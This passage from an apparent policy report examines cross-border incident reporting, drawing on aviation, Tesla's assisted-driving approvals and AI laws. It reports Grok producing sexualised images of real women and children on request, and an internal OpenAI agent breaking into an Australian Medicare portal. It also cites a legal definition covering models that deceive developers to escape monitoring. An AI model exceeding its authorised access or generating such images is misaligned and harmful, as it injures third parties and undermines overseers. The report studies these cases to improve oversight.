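The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Other authorities then validated the design by checking selected areas and accepting the FAA's findings on the rest. They had little reason to check MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not presented it as a safety-critical function, and pilots' manuals did not describe it.

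MCAS acted on a reading from one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The foreign authorities had therefore relied on an assessment with a serious gap.

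Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators found that a wrongly calibrated sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, whose crew regained control by switching off the motor that moves the tail. They logged neither that step nor the continuous stall warning, so the mechanics and the next crew did not know how serious the fault had been.

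The formal warning system then worked quickly. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor caused repeated nose-down movements, and other countries applied it to their own aircraft. The directive did not name MCAS, but Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later. By mid-November, any regulator could have known roughly what had happened.

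In early December, FAA staff estimated that if nobody corrected the design, a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life, according to documents that a US House committee released a year later. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, because it believed the directive would reduce the risk in the meantime.

The estimate works out at one accident for every 320 aircraft over their working lives. Fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019, so the estimate implied about one more fatal accident in this fleet over several decades. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about three months after the estimate, on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. MCAS had again responded to a false sensor reading. One early crash does not prove the estimate wrong, but the FAA had assumed that most pilots would handle the emergency, and investigators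 later criticised that assumption. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many alarms that a failed sensor would set off at once.

Better exchange of information would have prevented only some of these failures:

| What someone knew before the second crash | Who knew it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS had become more powerful during development | Boeing, and some FAA staff | Information: the safety reviewers did not have the full picture |
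| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most aircraft | Boeing, from 2017 | Information: Boeing told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash |
| Pilots had fought the same fault the day before | The previous Lion Air crew | Information: the log left out the most important facts |
| MCAS could overpower a crew after one sensor failed | Regulators and airlines, from November 2018 | Action: they kept the aircraft in service |
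| About 15 more fatal accidents were likely without a fix | The FAA, from December 2018 | Both: the FAA allowed flights to continue, and the estimate stayed out of public view |

More reports from Indonesia would not have solved the last two problems. The FAA already had strong evidence but chose a slow remedy. Foreign regulators had less evidence. They knew about the software and could have grounded the aircraft without US permission, but they deferred to the FAA as the authority that knew the design best.

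### Grounding the aircraft without waiting for the US

After the second crash, regulators abroad stopped deferring to the United States, the State of Design. China and Indonesia grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, the UK and the EU followed on 12 March. Canada acted on 13 March, after its officials had seen satellite data suggesting that the two flights had followed similar paths. The United States was among the last to act, grounding the aircraft later that day.

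When China acted, it had little technical evidence beyond the fact that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months. That was enough because airlines could cancel flights or use other aircraft while they waited for better evidence. B's clinics could not switch off the TB software as easily because they have no radiologists.

European and Canadian regulators also came to rely less on the FAA. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, told the FAA in 2019 that it would review the redesigned aircraft independently, without delegating the work. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly on 18 November 2020. Canada followed on 20 January 2021 and EASA on 27 January. Unlike the FAA, both allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that could distract them during an emergency. EASA also said it would do more of the assessment of future American designs itself.

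Both authorities still relied on the FAA's work, but they chose for themselves which parts to check and paid most attention to how ordinary pilots would cope.

### Two ways to approve a car

Under a 1958 UN agreement on road vehicles, a country that applies a UN regulation must accept approvals that other members issue under that regulation. The EU, the UK, Japan and Australia belong to the agreement, but the United States, Canada and China do not. If a member finds cars that do not match the approved type, it informs the authority that issued the approval, which must make the manufacturer correct the problem.

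This duty works well for a badly made brake but less well for AI. B's TB software matched the approved type exactly and still missed 30% of cases. A car's driving software could likewise be identical to the version that passed its tests and still perform poorly on another country's roads.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explains that in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks them once they are in use. This system relies heavily on surveillance because no official approves the vehicles beforehand.

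### What carmakers must tell the United States

Congress tightened the rules on foreign failures in 2000, after Ford replaced Firestone tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries without telling NHTSA. Part 579 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations now gives a manufacturer five working days to report a safety recall or other safety campaign abroad if it sells the same or a substantially similar vehicle in the US. The deadline is the same when a foreign government orders the recall. Each year, manufacturers must also list which of their foreign vehicles are substantially similar to American ones.

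There are sensible exceptions, for example if the faulty system does not perform the same function in any American model. Large manufacturers must also file quarterly reports that include claims about deaths abroad in similar vehicles. This requirement partly matches the FDA's rule for medical devices.

The list of similar vehicles is worth copying. A regulator for medical AI could require each developer to list every country where it sells the same software, with the local product name, version and cut-off. The regulator could then use the list to check whether a foreign recall involved software sold at home under a different name.

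But a recall rule depends on someone deciding that a defect exists. Software makes this decision less clear, because a developer can send cars a safer version overnight and describe it as a routine improvement. Warnings can spread quickly once a company calls an update a recall. Tesla recalled about two million American cars in December 2023 because its Autopilot system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. China's regulator announced a similar recall of 1.6 million cars about three weeks later.

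NHTSA also collects reports of individual crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance, under an order it issued in 2021 and last amended in June 2025. The order applies only to US roads and covers crashes in which the system was in use within 30 seconds of impact, with lighter reporting duties for driver assistance. It does not require companies to report the total distance driven with each system, so the counts cannot show which system crashes most often per kilometre. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may appear worse simply because it learns of more crashes.

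### Monitoring under UN rules

UN rules on automated driving features make surveillance a condition of approval. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their own lane while the driver does something else. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Manufacturers must report on how these systems perform, normally once a year.

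Both regulations are still changing. The European Transport Safety Council's letter *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) refers to a forthcoming second series of amendments to Regulation 171 that would let driver-assistance systems do more. A broader UN regulation for fully automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026 and would take effect in early 2027 if governments kept to that timetable. The draft requires manufacturers to make a structured argument that the system is safe and to keep testing that argument against evidence from the road.

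### Tesla's assisted driving in Europe

The clearest current test of these rules is a driver assistance system that Tesla developed in the United States. Tesla sold it in Europe as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. It can steer, change speed and follow a route while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

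RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026. It used Regulation 171 for the parts that fit existing rules and Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation for those that did not. Article 39, in a chapter titled *New Technologies or New Concepts*, allows an exemption if the manufacturer shows that the new technology is at least as safe as the rules would otherwise require. The approval is provisional at first and valid only in the country that grants it.

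According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the assessment took more than 18 months. Officials did over 1,000 test runs, spent more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. They compared test cars with the system to recent Teslas without it. They also checked how Tesla had collected its data, and their own experts reviewed the statistics. Electrek (2026) reports that more than 13,000 customers had ridden along in test cars.

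This is much more local evidence than B had for its TB software. Its main weakness is that people may behave differently in a test car. A trained or closely observed driver is likely to stay alert, but someone who has used the system every day for six months may not. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. RDW does not consider the US and European software versions comparable, so American experience cannot settle the question for Europe, but it is a good reason to watch European drivers closely.

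RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands in the first months "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but the distance is too short to show much about deaths. At five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the rate in Europe's safer countries, ordinary driving would produce an average of 0.12 deaths over 24 million kilometres and three over 600 million. The Dutch cars covered 24 million kilometres in about ten weeks, so they would need almost five years to cover 600 million. Ten countries with as many cars could do it in six months if they pooled their data. Less serious events, such as sudden braking or late takeovers by the driver, would reveal problems sooner.

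### How other countries responded

Under Article 39, the authority that grants a provisional approval must send the safety evidence to the Commission and every other member state without delay. Any of those states may accept the approval by writing to that authority. RDW therefore knows which countries rely on its decision, something A's regulator could not know in the TB example. The public sees much less of the evidence. Popa reports that Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed, and RDW does not always give details, citing commercially sensitive information.

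About a dozen member states have accepted the approval. Italy is the most populous of them, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Others wanted to examine it further first, and Finland's regulator has explained its reasons in unusual detail.

Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, regarded the system favourably overall but was still assessing it in June. It looked at slippery roads, and at overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view. According to Tesla's manual, the system does not work optimally on very winding roads. The agency also examined how quickly a driver could take over, since a driver with their hands off the wheel must first find it, perhaps while it is turning. It also considered Finnish driving habits, including speeding, which is common. Tesla allowed drivers to set a speed up to 50% above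 the detected limit, except on motorways.

Finland had only about 6,500 cars that could use the system, so a full second approval would have been hard to justify. Traficom instead used RDW's file and concentrated on what was different in Finland.

Larger countries got the product changed. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that Germany's transport ministry backed approval in October with the speed margin limited to 10%. RDW approved that reduction on 3 November, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that drivers must also hold the wheel above 130 km/h and that they get earlier warnings when they stop paying attention. RDW also approved the change of name, which applies to the car's display and the manual.

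All member states are due to consider EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France had been one of the main critics but will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The result remains open, and Jakobi describes a Commission letter stating that everyone involved still thinks further technical changes are needed before EU-wide approval.

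If the Commission refuses to authorise the system, the provisional approval ends six months later, and the national acceptances end with it. Cars built in conformity with the approval before then may still be sold and registered in countries that accepted it. This rule makes sense for a new type of headlamp, because it avoids scrapping parts, but it is less suitable for software that the manufacturer can switch off remotely. A refusal on safety grounds should state what happens to cars already using the system.

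If the vote succeeds, the Commission must propose changes to the UN regulation. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same technology without an exemption. The evidence from Tesla's cars will therefore influence the rules for all manufacturers, which is another reason to collect it carefully.

RDW is temporarily requiring Tesla to report every month instead of every year. It analyses the data and can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla. But Article 39 does not specify what data the countries that accept the approval will receive. According to Claims Journal, France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and prompt attention to feedback from drivers there. A small country may have less success with such a request. RDW could solve this by sending every accepting country the monthly figures, broken down by country,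 software version and type of road, along with the distance driven using the system.

### What other kinds of AI can borrow

The most useful thing to borrow is a named authority that stays responsible for the design wherever people use it. For the TB software, this would be A's regulator, which would receive reports from every importing country, look for patterns and tell all of them about a fix. A's taxpayers would pay for work that partly benefits patients elsewhere, but A's own patients would benefit from B's evidence, and A could charge the developer a fee. B must remain free to act first, as the 737 MAX shows, because an authority that approved a product may be slow to admit a mistake, especially if the developer is an important national company.

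Tracing individual units would also work well for AI systems. Each aircraft has a serial number and each car an identification number, so regulators can find the ones that need a repair. AI developers could give each clinic's installation a number linked to its software version and settings. This should cost little for software that already connects to the developer's server.

Compulsory fixes need more care because an update to AI software can help one country and harm another, as in the example of fixed and portable X-ray machines. An airworthiness directive usually prescribes the same repair for every aircraft of a type. A directive for AI should instead set a deadline for each country to act, but let the country choose between the update and a safe alternative, such as a human reader, until it has tested the new version locally.

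Aviation regulators also have advantages that most AI regulators lack. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, so the FAA and EASA can each know the main designs in depth. The FDA alone has cleared well over a thousand AI devices. If every hospital abroad reported every fault to the home regulator, the regulator's staff would need software to sort the reports and would read only a small share closely.

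Aircraft designs also change slowly enough that an investigation's findings are still useful when it ends. Indonesia's investigators took a year to publish their final report on Flight 610, and Ethiopia's took more than three and a half years to publish theirs on Flight 302. Tesla changed its system's speed margin, driver monitoring and name within eight months of the Dutch approval. Investigators of AI failures will often need to publish early findings and keep a working copy of the version that failed.

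Everyone notices an air crash, and that is the hardest of aviation's advantages to reproduce. Another annex to the Chicago Convention requires a country to investigate crashes on its territory and entitles the State of Design to take part. Flight recorders usually survive. B's 200 extra missed cases a year would outnumber the people on board Flight 610, but nobody would see them all together. B could still use some of this method by choosing 20 missed cases a year at random and fully investigating each one, with the X-ray, the software's log and an interview with the nurse.

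## General-purpose AI models that no regulator approves before release

Each aircraft design has one authority that stays responsible for it wherever the aircraft flies. General-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write, program or make images, mostly have no such authority, because in most countries a developer can release one without a regulator's approval.

Suppose a woman in country B asks a foreign chatbot about a cough that has lasted for weeks, and it tells her not to worry. B's regulator never approved the chatbot and has no file on it. Nobody imported it, so there may be no local representative to question, and no clinic bought it, so there is no purchase contract to enforce. The developer can replace the model overnight in every country and keep the same product name. An investigator who asks the same question a week later may get a good answer and not know whether the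 model has changed or the same model replied differently.

Some of these differences make surveillance easier. The developer's servers handle conversations from every country, so the company can search all of them for the same mistake, and it can correct it everywhere in one evening. B's TB programme needed months of laboratory tests to find its missed cases. But the company decides whether to search and whether to correct what it finds.

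### One faulty model inside many products

Many companies build products on a model that another company runs. Suppose an update makes one of these models drop the word "not" more often when it summarises long documents in Portuguese. A hospital in Brazil tells a patient to take a drug she should avoid, an insurer in Portugal rejects a valid claim, and an advice service in Mozambique wrongly tells a tenant that his landlord can evict him. A health regulator, an insurance supervisor and a consumer agency each get one complaint, and none has any reason to contact the others.

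The product companies may not notice either. Suppose 30 products use the model, and the update raises the average number of complaints about bad summaries from four a month to six for each product. A company that investigates when it receives nine or more complaints in a month has a 15% chance of doing so in the first month. Together, the 30 companies would receive about 180 complaints instead of 120, an increase that would almost never happen by chance.

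The model's developer could combine the complaints if its customers forwarded them, but a customer will probably check its own instructions and settings first. Regulators could combine them only if each complaint named the underlying model and its version. Even within the EU, the AI Office supervises the most capable models, while national authorities will generally receive reports about high-risk products that other companies build on those models. The AI Office and the national authorities will have to compare records to find a fault that several products share.

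### What model developers must report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

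A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, defines "undue delay" in days. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or breaches of fundamental rights. The developer must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report should include any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

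Two American states have similar laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version brought some key definitions closer to California's but kept a much shorter deadline.

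| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Does harm abroad count? | Can the authority pass reports to foreign regulators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | Probably | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | The law does not list them as recipients |
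| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Probably | Unclear |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Results of its safety measures, but not each incident | None for single incidents | The law covers AI that may affect users in Korea | It would have few incident reports to pass on |

Unlike Article 73, Article 55 does not specify where an incident must occur, so a developer should not assume that it can ignore deaths abroad. Some parts of the definition of a serious incident, such as breaches of fundamental rights under EU law, apply only to harm inside the EU.

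California's law has no territorial limit but covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control over a model, each of which counts only if it causes death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The fourth is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

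If the chatbot's advice about coughs led to 60 deaths in B, California would therefore not require a report. The European code would give the developer ten days to report the deaths, if deaths in B count.

Neither California nor the EU specifically asks developers to report the country where the harm occurred. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The EU's list is much longer and includes the victims and the chain of events. An official could therefore easily read a report about a model sold in 100 countries without learning which of them to warn.

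California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. B's best chance of seeing a report is for the federal government to receive it and decide to forward it. B cannot get a copy through a public records request, because the reports are exempt (CalMatters, 2025). The office will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

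New York's office can send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. That phrase could include a foreign regulator, and the office may consider the need to coordinate with other agencies. But the exemption that keeps these reports from the public is a New York rule and would not bind B, so the office would be wise to get a written promise of confidentiality before sharing them.

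South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is a more useful model for countries that need someone to contact, because it requires large foreign companies to appoint a Korean representative. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists the thresholds for this requirement, one of which is a million average daily users in Korea. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the representative must answer the government's questions, and the ministry can suspend a dangerous service. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law's safety and incident response duties for developers of high-performance models.

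The penalties are small. The maximum fine for not appointing a representative is 30 million won, about $21,000, and the ministry promised a one-year grace period. For a company with yearly revenue of a trillion won, another of the thresholds, that fine would be 0.003% of revenue. The power to suspend a service probably matters more to such a company.

In early December 2026, the United States still had no federal duty to report AI incidents. The draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Representative Moran, 2026) would also require reports of serious harm that a developer avoided only by luck, for example because a user lacked the skill to cause it. A broader draft, which PYMNTS describes, would send reports of critical incidents to the Commerce Department. California and New York let their state offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. New York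 would still get a copy of each report, while California might not.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed children. Regulators in many countries responded within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Law | Action |
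|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Information technology law | Gave X 72 hours to act and report back |
| 8 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Internet and communications laws | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation into X |
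| 14 January | California's attorney general | State law | Opened an investigation into xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened formal proceedings against X |
| 3 February | UK data protection regulator | Data protection law | Opened an investigation |
| 17 February | Irish data protection regulator | GDPR | Opened an inquiry into X |

The authorities used laws on online content, communications and privacy, most of which predate chatbots. No incident-reporting law for AI seems to have played a part. California's did not apply because its definition of critical safety incidents does not include sexualised images. The European code fits better, since it covers serious harm to mental health and breaches of fundamental rights, and xAI had signed its safety chapter. If xAI knew of such harm by 2 January, its report would have been due on 17 January. By then, the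 Commission had ordered xAI to keep the evidence, and two countries had blocked the product. It is not publicly known whether xAI sent a report.

Regulators hardly needed each other's files because anyone could see the images on X. They learned of one another's decisions from the news, and in February dozens of privacy regulators signed a joint statement on AI-generated images. They did not publicly report exchanging confidential evidence during these weeks. An alert system would have done little to help detect this failure, but it might have helped officials compare what X was telling each of them.

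Only some of the fixes applied in every country. On 9 January, X limited image requests in public replies to paying subscribers, but people could still make images elsewhere in the product. On 14 January, it said it would stop Grok on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for all users. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Whether this block protected a woman depended on the law where the person making the image was, although the model was the same everywhere. Reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get it to produce sexualised images.

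Malaysia and Indonesia had not approved Grok before its release, but blocking it gave them leverage. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February.

### An OpenAI agent in Australia

Nobody outside OpenAI could see the next failure. The company had asked an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

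| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
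| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents date it to 19 June. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) also puts it in June.

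The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. The longest delay was the time OpenAI took to notice and record the incident, up to 54 days. It found the incident in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, then took at least another 29 days to write to Australia. The warning took nine days to get through the government to the officials responsible for AI safety, and the announcement followed five days later. A better contact address could have saved several of the nine days, and a reporting deadline could have saved most of the 29.

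None of the laws in the first table would clearly have helped Australia. The breach injured nobody, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so California's definition probably does not cover it. New York's law was not yet in force. The European code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which would have expired on 17 August if OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August. It is uncertain whether this limit applies when an internal model attacks a server outside the EU. Even if it does, the report would have gone to EU officials, who were not required to notify the Australian government.

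The email was also easy to misread. It accurately described a security vulnerability that a model had found and used, but agencies get similar messages from helpful strangers. Ministers said they were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing 12 days later. A warning about an autonomous agent should start with what the agent did and whether it could still be doing it, then describe the vulnerable server.

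Australia closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, but this protects only one server. Only OpenAI could change the agent, and without a change it might have attacked a portal in another country the next day. Shortly before the breach became public, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. The framework is the company's own policy, so OpenAI can change it. Australia's government plans an AI safety law for 2027.

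### Which channels carry real warnings

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public AI Incidents Monitor that contains more incidents than any other channel between governments. It uses software to find and group news reports from around the world. It would have picked up the Grok incident within days, but it could not have picked up the Medicare breach before 24 September, and it would miss B's undiagnosed TB patients unless a journalist wrote about them. News coverage is also a poor measure of how often incidents happen, since one famous victim may produce more articles than a thousand ordinary ones.

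In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, which lists 29 items for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The framework sets a format for reports but does not transmit them. Countries that adopted it could compare their records much more easily. The European Commission says it wants its own approach to reports under Article 73 to align with both the framework and the monitor, but that statement does not cover reports on general-purpose models.

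AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members develop test methods and try them together, for example by running the same tests in several languages. They have no shared duty to report incidents. Australia and the US are both members, but Australia's institute apparently heard about the Medicare breach from inside its own government.

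The newest channel is between the United States and China, whose officials discussed it in New York on 20 September 2026. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of incidents that threaten national security. Their leaders agreed to it days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American text says "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and the Chinese text says "AI incidents". The difference is probably only in vocabulary, since the White House calls AI "super intelligence", but the two governments still need to agree on what the terms cover for an alert system to work.

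They have not published such an agreement. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details of the channel. There is no public sign that either side has used the channel.

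Even a working channel of this kind would do little for B, because it is meant for incidents serious enough to cause a crisis between two governments. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice in a third country is unlikely to cause one. The only channel known to have carried a confidential warning about a model to a foreign government is a public inbox, which OpenAI emailed.

### Proposals for an international exchange

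The more detailed plans are still national. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, proposes a voluntary hub for AI incidents. It bases the hub on the confidential system through which American pilots report safety problems, including their own mistakes, and on the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number.

The second idea would work well across borders, as security teams all over the world already use CVE numbers. If the Portuguese summary fault had a number linked to the model version, the hospital, the insurer and the advice service could each find out in minutes whether their product was affected, without knowing about one another. But an international version should not depend on one government's money. The US government funds the CVE list, and in April 2025 the funding contract came within a day of lapsing.

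The need for secrecy is a serious objection to any exchange of reports. A report that explains how an agent broke into a portal could teach others to do the same, and a developer may fear that the least careful member will leak its trade secrets. Members could reduce both risks by sharing the protective step first and withholding the details until a fix is available, as with other security flaws. Most recipients of a warning about the Medicare agent would have needed to know which systems to check, but not what instructions the agent sent to the server.

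Rivalry between the US and China is harder to deal with. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report accusations of AI theft alongside the talks. A government that reports an accident reveals something about its models and weaknesses to its rival. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a technical accident could look like an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

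Rival governments have agreed to warn each other of accidents before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both the Soviet Union and the United States signed. Broadly, a country must notify others when radioactive material may cross a border and could affect another country's safety, and the convention specifies what information it must give. This precedent is encouraging, but AI incidents may be harder to detect. Sweden had detected Chernobyl's radiation before Moscow admitted the accident, so the Soviet government could not have hidden it for long. By contrast, Australia's agencies did not notice the agent in their own portal. A country that expects to escape detection has less reason to report an incident, so an AI exchange would need some independent way to find incidents, such as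 better monitoring by the owners of the websites that agents visit.

A group of governments could afford the staff to read incident reports, though critics could also object that there would be too many, especially if near misses count. Suppose a company reviews five billion runs and finds an unauthorised action in one of every ten million. It would send 500 reports. Ten such companies would send 5,000, and reading them at two hours each would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. The European code also lets developers combine similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. The objection is stronger if every wrong chatbot answer counts, so an exchange should leave those to the numbered list of faults.

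The members of the safety institutes' network could start before the United States and China agree on anything. Each could name an office that answers day and night and give its address to every large developer. Countries outside the network, such as B, could add their own offices to the same list. Developers would agree to write to the affected country within 72 hours of recognising that a model had caused serious harm or broken into a system there. They would also agree to copy the other members, unless a security flaw required a delay. If OpenAI had followed this rule from 12 August, its warning would have reached the right people in Canberra by 15 August.

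## Who answers for harm far from the developer

Even if a warning about the TB software reaches every country that uses it, someone still has to correct the software, compensate the patients whose TB it missed, and explain to the public why clinics kept using it. A regulator can order the correction, a court can award compensation, and a parliament can demand the explanation. Because these processes are separate, a developer that has obeyed every regulator may still owe damages, and a patient who wins damages may never learn why officials approved the product.

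### The firm that stands in for a foreign developer

Under the European Commission's *Article 22*, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before selling a high-risk AI system there. Blue Note Logic's *Authorised Representatives's obligations* says the representative must check that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and completed the required assessment, and must keep the documents ready for the authorities.

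The authorities may deal with the representative instead of the developer. Under Article 22, the representative must end its mandate if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, and must immediately tell the authority why. The authority gets a useful warning but loses its local contact just when it has questions.

According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Importers / Distributors / Authorized Representatives of High-risk AI systems* (2024), importers must verify the developer's assessment before sale, put their own name and address on the system, and inform others if it poses a risk.

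EU device law requires more of the representative, which must forward complaints to the developer, cooperate on corrective actions and have a regulatory expert permanently available. If the developer has not met its general obligations, the representative is liable with it for defective devices. But the representative may be a small consultancy that acts for dozens of companies. It can give an authority the file on the TB software but has no way to reduce the number of cases the software misses.

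A developer that breaks these rules of the AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Authorities can fine representatives too (Friedl, 2025). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000. Collecting the money is harder, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce another state's fines. An EU authority may have to rely on the developer's assets in Europe, or on its wish to keep selling there.

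### What an importing regulator can enforce

B can restrict the software without help from another country if its law gives its regulator the usual powers. The regulator can then suspend the approval, stop new sales and order clinics to stop using the software. If the software runs on servers abroad, B may also be able to make internet providers block it.

But these orders remove the software without improving it. B's 50 clinics see about 83 people with TB in a month, and the software flags about 58 of them. Without it, nurses would still refer some of those 58 because of their symptoms, but others would go home untested.

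B can also tell its clinics to lower the cut-off, if the developer lets them change that setting. Only the developer can retrain the model. B can order it to, but B's inspectors and courts have no power in A, and A's regulator may have no legal reason to help if the software works as approved in A's hospitals.

B's real leverage is therefore its market. Malaysia and Indonesia obtained safeguards on Grok after blocking it, but X had many users in both countries. Suppose B's clinics screen 50,000 people a year and pay the developer $1 for each, or $50,000 in total, while retraining the model for portable machines would cost $300,000. The developer might reasonably leave B rather than retrain the model. Ten countries with the same contract would together pay $500,000 a year, which could make retraining worthwhile. Regulators in importing countries should therefore agree on what they want from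 a developer, as well as exchange warnings about it.

### Claims under the EU's new liability law

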